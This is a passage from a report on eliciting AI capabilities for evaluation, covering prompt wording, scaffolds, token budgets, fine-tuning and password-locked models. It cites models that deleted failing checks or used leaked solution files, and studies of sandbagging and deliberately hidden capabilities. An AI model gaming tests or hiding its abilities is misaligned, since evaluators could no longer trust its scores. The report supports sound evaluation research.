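They also ran a controlled comparison to separate the two effects. Four models answered questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings each, five times per wording, with some randomness in their output. Compared with five attempts at the same wording, five attempts with different wordings raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was SimpleQA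 with a model that got only about 1% of its questions right.

An extreme case shows why varying the wording changes both measures. Suppose a question has ten wordings, and the model always succeeds on four of them and always fails on the other six. A tester who picks one wording at random and runs it five times has a 40% chance of seeing five successes and a 60% chance of seeing none. If the tester instead picks a wording at random from all ten for each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 92% and the chance of five is 1%. Repeating one prompt therefore makes a model look less capable and more dependable than it is for people who phrase things in their own way. A tester limited to five attempts should vary the wording.

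Access@k also has a weakness, because it rewards guessing. A model that picks at random among four options would get an Access@5 of 76%, because 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. The MMLU figures for "at least one" probably include many lucky guesses. Guessing also makes it harder to interpret a striking result for six Qwen3 models, open models from China that can either answer at once or reason in writing first. On MMLU, switching on the reasoning lowered their average accuracy from 70.1% to 67.1% but raised the share of questions they answered correctly under at least one wording from 86.3% to 89.5%. The reasoning may have helped the models use more of their knowledge, or it may only have made their answers more variable. On open-ended mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, a success under one wording is much better evidence that a model can solve the problem.

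The choice between the two measures can also change which model looks better. Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by 2 points or less, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 62 (53%). Such reversals are less surprising when the means are so close. With two attempts, for example, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean accessibility, so if two models have the same mean, a model that leads on one measure must trail on the other. Only 8 of the 118 pairs had statistically significant gaps of more than 2 points in opposite directions on the two measures.

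Some of those gaps were large, though. On BFCL, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small open model, on Reliable@5, but 6.8 points lower on Access@5. A company automating its bookings would prefer the OpenAI model. Someone who could check each result and try again would get more tasks done with Qwen, but would need about 28% more attempts per solvable task.

For dangerous capabilities, Access@k is usually the more relevant measure because an attacker can retry. But using it assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run the attack and see whether it works, while a novice with five conflicting laboratory procedures may be unable to tell which one is right. The appropriate *k* depends on whose effort the test is meant to match. With millions of users, even a very low accessibility will produce some successes.

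These percentages may not apply to today's strongest models, because most of the models tested were small and open, and the wordings came from a language model rather than from records of what people type. But there is evidence that stronger models are also sensitive to wording. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 test runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. As agents, these models often coped well with technical faults such as a service timing out, yet a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. The researchers ran every task five times, and they criticise the NIST draft for treating the number of trials mainly as a balance between cost and precision. Repeated trials also distinguish a model that always solves the same 70% of tasks from one that solves any task 70% of the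 time, even though both get the same average score.

Measuring accessibility need not take more model runs than an ordinary test. Faghih and colleagues found that trying two wordings on half of the questions estimated the mean about as precisely as a conventional score on the same questions, on every test except the small MATH-500. Estimating how many questions are reliable took more data, and the two-wording method worked well for this only on tests with at least 600 questions.

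### Letting models search for prompts and capabilities

People soon run out of ideas for prompts, and much of the search is now automatic. The simplest *prompt optimisers* have a language model propose many instructions, score each on a set of tasks and keep the best. Others give the model its earlier attempts and their scores and prompt it to improve on them, or combine and mutate successful prompts over several generations. DSPy, a programming framework, jointly tunes all the prompts in a chain of model calls.

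Prompt optimisers do not always improve results. Faghih and colleagues ran two, GEPA and MIPROv2, on five models. GEPA has a model reflect on failed attempts and rewrite the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches over instructions and solved examples. On TruthfulQA, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.7%, and the share of questions that the models answered correctly under every wording rose from 19.2% to 28.3%. On GSM8K, where the models had little room to improve, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6%. The search made 18% of the GSM8K problems less accessible and 11% more accessible. The worst case was a small Gemma model tuned with GEPA, for which 35% of the problems became less accessible. A tester who assumed that a tuned prompt was at least as good as the original would have understated what these models could do on GSM8K, which is another reason to run the original prompt as well.

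Even on TruthfulQA, where the optimisers helped, 18% of the questions became less accessible. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similarly mixed effect across 21 models on the same test. Average accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 45.1%, but 21% of the questions became more accessible and 20% became less so. Testers looking for an upper bound should therefore keep the results from every prompt, since a model may solve some tasks only with the prompt that has the lower average.

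Trying more prompts sometimes reveals nothing new. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the search produced seven alternatives to the original prompts, and the best one solved every example that any of the others solved. The system got 49 of the 120 new examples wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. In 40 of those 49, it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. The search had slightly changed how readily the system accepted claims but had not made it better at checking them. When every prompt fails on the same tasks, a tester will probably learn more from a different kind of elicitation, such as tools or fine-tuning, than from another prompt. However, all seven alternatives came from one search, so someone with a different idea for a prompt might still succeed.

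An optimiser selects whatever scores well, even if the high score comes from a mistake in the scoring rule. *Beyond Leaderboards* therefore recommends a null-agent check before any automatic tuning. The tester runs a dummy agent that makes no real attempt at the task, and if it scores well, the scoring rule needs fixing.

Prompt optimisers need a task to start from, but a model can also generate the tasks. In a typical system, one model proposes a task unlike those already in its archive and writes the instructions and a scoring rule. A second model attempts the task, and the first uses the result to choose the next one. After many rounds, the archive shows roughly what the second model can and can't do, including things that nobody thought to put in a standard test. This open-ended search could help find risks that developers have not yet identified, which few of them have promised to look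 for. But the first model may set a question with no correct answer, or accept a wrong answer, and it will struggle to test a model with more knowledge than it has. People need to check any important finding by hand before they treat it as a capability.

To use an *investigator model*, the tester starts by describing a behaviour, and the investigator writes prompts meant to bring it out of the target model. Developers train the investigator by reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores how well each response matches the description and the investigator learns to write prompts that get higher-scoring responses. Once trained, it can often find prompts for a new behaviour much faster than a search from scratch. However, the prompts may supply the very content the tester is looking for. If the tester wants to know whether the target can explain a chemical process, and the prompt already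 contains most of the explanation, the result shows only that the target can repeat it. Testers can guard against this by reading the prompts, penalising any that contain the answer, and checking whether plainer versions also succeed. A behaviour that appears only under a strange, highly tuned prompt shows what the target can do under that prompt, but is very weak evidence about what it tends to do.

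### Failures that look like inability

A model may fail an attempt for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may have refused, or given the right answer in a form the scoring program could not read, which is probably why GPT-3 scored below chance on the coin-flip test. The answer key may be wrong. The company running the model may be serving a degraded version, such as one with its parameters rounded to save memory or with a bug in how the software formats conversations.

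Average scores hide all of these, so the International Network tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs, and to sort the failures into categories. If there are too many to read, a program can search for typical refusal phrases, or a judge model can scan for problems as long as people check a sample of its verdicts. To catch a degraded version, evaluators can run the exploratory tasks and compare the results with the developer's published scores. They need to explain any large discrepancy before the main test begins.

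A model's score depends on how testers count refusals. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 tasks, solves 30, and refuses the other 20. Counting refusals as failures gives 30%. Leaving them out gives 37.5%, but this assumes that the refused tasks were no easier or harder than the rest. If the model could have done all 20, the true figure would be 50%. Testers who can't get a version of the model with fewer safeguards should report a range of 30% to 50%, because the success rate of an attacker who got past the refusals could fall anywhere within it.

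Grading errors can distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers found scoring errors in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customer service requests. One of their measures was whether an agent could tell which tasks it would get right. A wrong answer key makes an agent that solved a task look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, scores on this measure improved for almost every agent.

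Testers also need a rule for which failures they may fix and when. METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024) distinguish real failures from spurious ones, which come from the test or from easily removed obstacles. Testers may correct spurious failures even during the final test, either by fixing the cause and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. They should try in good faith to overcome real failures while tuning, but must leave any that remain in the final test as they are. When a failure could be classed either way, testers may fix it during the final test, or they may deal with at least the five most important types of failure during tuning and count whatever is left as real.

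This rule leaves room for judgement, and a tester who examines only the failures will raise the score, because every correction turns a failure into a success. Some successes are also false. The International Network's examples include models that searched for the answers online, found a solution file left in the test environment, or deleted the checks their code was failing. A fair review covers a random sample of successes as well as failures and applies the same standard of evidence to changing either.

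## Adding tools, agent software and computing time

Models fail some tasks whatever the prompt because they need something a prompt cannot provide, such as a way to run a program and see the result. Testers then have to change the software around the model or let it work for longer. Such changes have overturned several published results, but the best-known figures often combine the effects of better tools and extra attempts.

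### How a scaffold works

A language model only writes text. A scaffold turns that text into actions by repeating four steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes its next action, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the model's text and runs it, usually on an isolated machine where mistakes do no damage.
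4. The scaffold adds the output to the record and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on turns, tokens, time or money.

In ReAct, a very common design, the model writes some short reasoning before each action. Triframe, which METR often uses, is more elaborate. Before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then runs only the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, are mostly simple loops with long, detailed prompts, although Claude Code can also start helper agents.

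The model rereads the record at every step, so the total number of tokens it reads rises quickly. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in all. Some recent models can't read more than 200,000 tokens at once. For longer tasks, many scaffolds use *compaction*, replacing the older part of the record with a summary written by the model.

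### Where runs lose points

Any of these steps can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a hacking competition in which their team's agents could not connect to outside machines. About two-thirds of the 62 challenges required such connections. Their three agents solved five, three and two challenges, while the best agent from another team solved 20.

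If the scaffold cuts long outputs short, the model may never see the line it needs, but leaving them whole uses up space in the model's context window. In 2024, METR found that a publicly available version of ReAct did very poorly until they added code to handle long outputs and commands that never finished.

Other runs end too early. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes runs that GPT-5 ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but still submitted it. Anthropic found that under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. A request to the model may also time out, and a scaffold that doesn't retry it will record a failure.

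METR's March 2024 guidelines separate spurious failures from real ones, and later guidance on such problems follows much the same pattern. Testers start with basic elicitation. At a minimum, the model can reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long to read at once, and it has had enough fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools. After this, testers read and sort the failed runs.

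METR suggests several signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, the model repeatedly errs in the same direction, and the same fix works on nearly every task. METR treats failures separately, as trade-offs, when a fix would help with one task and harm another.

| What the tester sees | METR's category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cut off part of the task instructions | Spurious | This is a software bug |
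| The model submitted without checking, with most of its budget left | Spurious | A reminder of the remaining budget helps on most tasks |
| The model checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens | Trade-off | Telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere |
| The model's summary of earlier steps left out an important fact | Trade-off | Longer summaries use up reading space |
| The model misunderstood a difficult technical idea | Real limit | There is no obvious remedy |

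METR called its advice informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as described. As a useful final step, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to do so. In 2024, second teams reran two published hacking tests and got much higher scores.

### Project Naptime

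The first was *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave models the source code of small programs with security flaws. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the model had to write an input too long for the program's memory, so that the program printed a score it could not normally reach. In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, it had to make the program crash. The models did badly, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

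Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to reply with the final input and nothing else, so it could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which lets the user pause a program and inspect its memory. Naptime also checked automatically whether each attack had worked. The model had up to 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each.

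The best scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. These widely quoted figures compare a single attempt without tools to up to 20 attempts with tools. The 24% and 76% also came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76% with Naptime, had scored 16% in the original paper. Glazunov and Brand's full results for GPT-4 Turbo can be used to separate the effect of the tools from these other differences.

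| Test | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| Same, with an unintended easy solution removed | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, the tools accounted for most of the gain, even with a single attempt. On memory corruption, they added only 4 points to a single attempt but 34 points over 20 attempts, so the improvement depended on having both tools and repeated attempts. Part of the rise from the original 16% came from software that Glazunov and Brand added to detect crashes more reliably, not from the model. This software alone doubled the score to 32%. Many of the programs also had an easy, unintended way to crash them, and without it the final score was 55%.

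The tools helped weaker models much less. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% without tools and 21% with them, and Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain several tools together. But some of the poor performance came from the prompt, which never mentioned that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence about the flaw raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72%.

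### InterCode-CTF

The second test, InterCode-CTF, has 100 high-school-level hacking exercises. In each, the model must find a *flag*, a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system. *InterCode* (2023) notes that people and agents can rarely solve such a challenge in one try, but its agent allowed only 10 actions per task, showed the model only its last five actions and cut every output to 500 characters. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks.

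In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on 85 capture-the-flag tasks, having left out 15 others, mostly because they needed websites that no longer worked. With the original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. The researchers read the logs and saw that agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it, and had tried to use programs that weren't installed. They then allowed more turns and longer outputs, installed the missing programs, and had the model reason before each action and make a plan partway through. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 79 of the 85 in up to five attempts. When a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote the plan, the total was 81.

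Petrov and Volkov later described this work as raising GPT-4o from 40% to 92% in five weeks, but the 40% was GPT-4's score on the full set of 100 tasks. In the closest comparison for GPT-4o, the model solved 43 tasks in ten attempts with the old agent and 79 in five attempts with the new one, which is still a very large gain.

No single change explains the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues' best version solved four fewer tasks when they went back to 10 turns, three fewer without the extra software, and eight fewer with the original way of reading the model's commands. Memorisation may also have helped. When asked to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent got nine right, and on one task it went to a website that belonged to a different exercise. The researchers still believe that most of the improvement was real. The rise from 43 to 79 with the same model and tasks supports this,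 since GPT-4o could have remembered answers under the old agent too.

### Why METR found a smaller gain

In the same year, METR measured how much a team could improve a model that its developer had already prepared well. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. A basic agent succeeded about 5% of the time when it used GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time with the June 2023 version, and METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points.

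To improve on this, METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose by 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

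METR's agent started from a much stronger position than the ones in the hacking tests, because even its basic version could reason, use a command line and run Python. The original CyberSecEval 2 prompt allowed none of these. Fixing a badly restricted test usually brings a much larger gain than refining a reasonable one. METR's agents also got no second try after a wrong submission. They had to handle many kinds of task, so no single specialised tool could help as much as a debugger helps with memory errors.

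METR also kept its tasks out of development. Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent by reading its logs on InterCode-CTF and reported no separate evaluation set, so some of their gain may not carry over to new exercises. Researchers chose the two hacking tests for a second look because the published scores seemed too low, so large corrections were more likely.

METR's figure of 26 points may be too high, because they spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training. Their figure of 8 points may be too low, because they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out several obvious techniques. Testers today will probably gain more from first making sure that the model has working tools, can see their output and follows instructions than from building an elaborate arrangement of advisers and raters.

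### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 8 points on one test may be harder to achieve than a gain of 30 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert gains into a common unit, the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with computing power *C* scores *p*, and scores *p\** once someone adds a tool or a better prompt. Let *C′* be the training compute that a model would need to score *p\** without the addition. Then

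compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 and that some had a gain above 20. Many of these figures are lower bounds, so 20 is not an upper limit, although people often quote the result as a range of five to twenty times, as the AI Security Institute does. The largest gain, above 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions and was measured on tests of that skill. The same training brought no gain on many other tests. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on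 many tests and made each answer about ten times as expensive.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, took their data from other papers and have little confidence in any individual estimate. It is also unclear how gains combine. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the data were too limited for good forecasts. Developers now build several of the surveyed techniques into their models before release, so multiplying a 2026 model's training compute by five or twenty would count some of the benefit twice.

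Extra computing during use can also replace some training. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, it takes about 25 times as much compute in use (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

### How much the choice of scaffold matters

Evidence from recent models is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best agents built by outsiders with the best models in a minimal scaffold on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair real software. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the outside agents' largest advantage, in late 2024, at almost 40%. The gap had begun to narrow by AISI's latest tests, possibly because SWE-bench was becoming too easy. The research group Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on a checked subset of SWE-bench by up to 11 percentage points for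 GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Given the work that has gone into Claude Code and Codex, sceptics have asked whether these products would do better than METR's own scaffolds. METR's earlier tests suggested they probably would not, and METR checked again in 2026 with newer versions of both. It measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of simulated resamplings of the data, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR points out that a person usually checks the work of both products, which its tests don't allow.

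*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger effects with five models on GAIA, a test of general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The paper compared ReAct with a scaffold that writes a plan first and another that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, leaving out runs affected by a software fault. With those runs counted as failures, the difference was 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was 6 points.

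Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The results did not support this, since Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from planning on the harder questions. However, the ReAct agent had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the 28 points may come from the tool. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

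A complicated scaffold therefore does not guarantee a better score, though a simple one may miss much of what the model can do. Testers looking for an upper bound should try at least two quite different scaffolds on a small set of tasks and read the failures from each before choosing one.

### Larger budgets

Since late 2025, test results have depended much more on how much computing the test allows. AISI and the security company Irregular ran private hacking tasks with far higher token limits than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

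McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to other subjects. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold with compaction, and let each model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been received. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from a typical published level to the largest they tried. FrontierMath has advanced mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, HealthBench has medical conversations, and the other two tests involve programming and command-line work.

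| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Computing matters on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but the gains there are small because the typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these two tests when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the small usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

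Longer tasks also need more tokens. In AISI's data on hacking and METR's on software, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

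The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI still uses the smaller budget for some comparisons, because otherwise the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

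A larger token budget does not always help much. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million on its software tasks, the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed. This result covers only one model and one scaffold, but it shows that testers should measure the effect of a larger budget rather than assume it helps.

### Drawing and reading a budget curve

Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs. They run each task several times with the largest token budget available to them and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. For any smaller budget *b*, the score *y*(*b*) is the share of runs that succeeded within *b* tokens. They plot *y*(*b*) against *b*, with *b* on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the budget by the same amount.

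McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the right-hand end. If *B* is the largest budget,

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 50% at 5 million tokens and 53% at 10 million, then *g* is 3 / 0.30, or about 10. They describe a curve as levelling off if *g* is below 1. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million.

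A curve that is still rising at *B* shows that some runs succeeded only in the second half of the budget. The tester chose the stopping point, often to limit cost, and more runs might have succeeded soon after it. The final score is therefore only a lower bound. But the slope doesn't show how much further the score would rise. MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period it examined, so extending the line to a much larger budget could overstate what a model can do.

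Small tests make the slope unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems and ran each one five times per condition. One extra success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points to the score and gives a *g* of 5.5, well above their threshold. Even with 100 tasks, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to class a curve as still rising. Testers should report how many late successes occurred and on which tasks.

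A flat curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of the unsuccessful runs ended this way, before using all their tokens. The curves could not keep rising once the models stopped trying new ideas. A different scaffold, or a prompt that suggests a fresh approach, might have made good use of the remaining tokens.

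The low-budget end of the curve can also mislead. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment under *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, notes that cutting off a long run early does not show the best an agent could do with a small budget. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring, whereas one told it has only 5 million may go straight for an answer. To learn what a user with little money could achieve, testers need separate runs in which they tell the model about the smaller limit.

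### One long run or several short ones

Testers can spend a token budget on one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that together used the same number of tokens. At the largest budget, the ten runs produced at least one correct answer on 61% of Humanity's Last Exam questions, compared with 42% for the single run. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget raised the share only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, it did not help until the total reached at least 23 million tokens, because shorter runs ended before the model had got far enough.

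Letting a model answer more than once within a run also helps, especially if it learns which answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic only from users who can recognise a success. Even the gain without feedback may be overstated, because a run counted as successful if the model gave the right answer at any point, even if it then abandoned it. Scores on most of the tests fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer.

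### Choosing a budget

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with five runs each would cost about $5,000, which a government or large developer could afford. Longer projects cost far more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. A single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Many other programming tests limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task.

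Irregular proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high for very small budgets, because almost nothing works, and rises again for very large ones, because the extra money goes to runs that can no longer recover from their mistakes. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a business. It is too low for a test of severe misuse, because a well-funded attacker who needs only one success would pay more than the minimum to get it. For that purpose, testers should match the attacker's budget, or raise the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget" based on the second approach.

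Testers should also record the date of the result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. A budget that only a government would spend on one task this year may be within a small group's means in a year or two, so testers should keep the full curve of capability against spending and recheck which part of it each kind of user can afford.

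## Fine-tuning, and checking that elicitation works

Some models still fail a task even with good tools and a large budget. A tester who can train the model can then fine-tune it on the task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the tester collects demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the tester scores the model's own attempts, and training makes it produce more attempts like those that scored well.

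If earlier training has left a model with a habit of answering some questions badly, hundreds of prompts may all produce the same poor answers. Fine-tuning changes the habit directly, so the tester doesn't need to find the right prompt. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so a tester who sees a better score has to work out whether the model already had the ability or learned it during fine-tuning.

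### Telling a revealed capability from a taught one

Whether fine-tuning brings out a latent capability or teaches a new one matters mainly because someone with few resources may be able to do the first, whereas the second takes more data and computing (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). A higher score after fine-tuning does not show which has happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself.

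The number of examples is one clue. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is often enough. Its measure is *excess description length* (EDL). Before the model trains on a question, it gives the correct answer some probability *p*, and its surprise at that answer is −log₂ *p* bits. If ℓᵢ is the surprise at the *i*-th of *n* training answers, and *L* is the average surprise on new questions after training, then

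EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *nL*.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a surprise of 2 bits per question, and training brings both down to 0.1 bits. The first model gets there after one example. Its total surprise over ten examples is 2 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.9 bits, so its EDL is 2.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 bits. The second model improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average surprise of about 1.05 bits, so its EDL is about 1,000 × (1.05 − 0.1) = 950 bits. Both models reach the same final score, but the second had to absorb about 500 times as much information.

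One example can have a large effect because it may only have to show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. If a model can already add, one example is enough to show it which reply the tester wants.

The number of parameters that have to change also helps show whether fine-tuning is teaching a new skill or bringing out an existing one. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

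An early gain can be misleading, however, because models also learn the expected answer format within a few examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring surprise only on the answer, not the words around it.

Testers also need held-out tasks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, most models scored close to perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration of a won or drawn game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had seen. Testing against a different opponent would have shown whether the model had learned to play.

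Finally, testers can use the same examples to train a comparison model that lacks the capability. The examples probably taught that model whatever it gains. Taylor and colleagues did this with a small model they knew was not hiding anything, and one demonstration raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 percentage points. If a suspect model had gained 12 points on those tasks, only 2 would have needed another explanation. The comparison is rough when the models differ in size, because a small model may also have less latent ability for the examples to bring out.

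### Models with a known hidden capability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true capability, so nobody can say how much of it an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by building models whose hidden capability they knew. A *password-locked model* does a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it does not. The researchers then try to restore the good performance without using the password, and calculate

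recovery rate = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

They made their locked programming model in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a capable model with 7 billion parameters on solutions written by GPT-4. This was the strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters to imitate the strong one, so that it attempted every problem but usually failed.
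3. They took a fresh copy of the capable model and trained it to imitate the strong model when the password was present and the weak model when it was absent.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts without it contained a different phrase instead, so that only the correct password would work. The researchers made similar models for competition mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code and for the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They used separate problems for locking, eliciting and scoring.

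On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, however, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter. The EDL measure supports this, since a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information.

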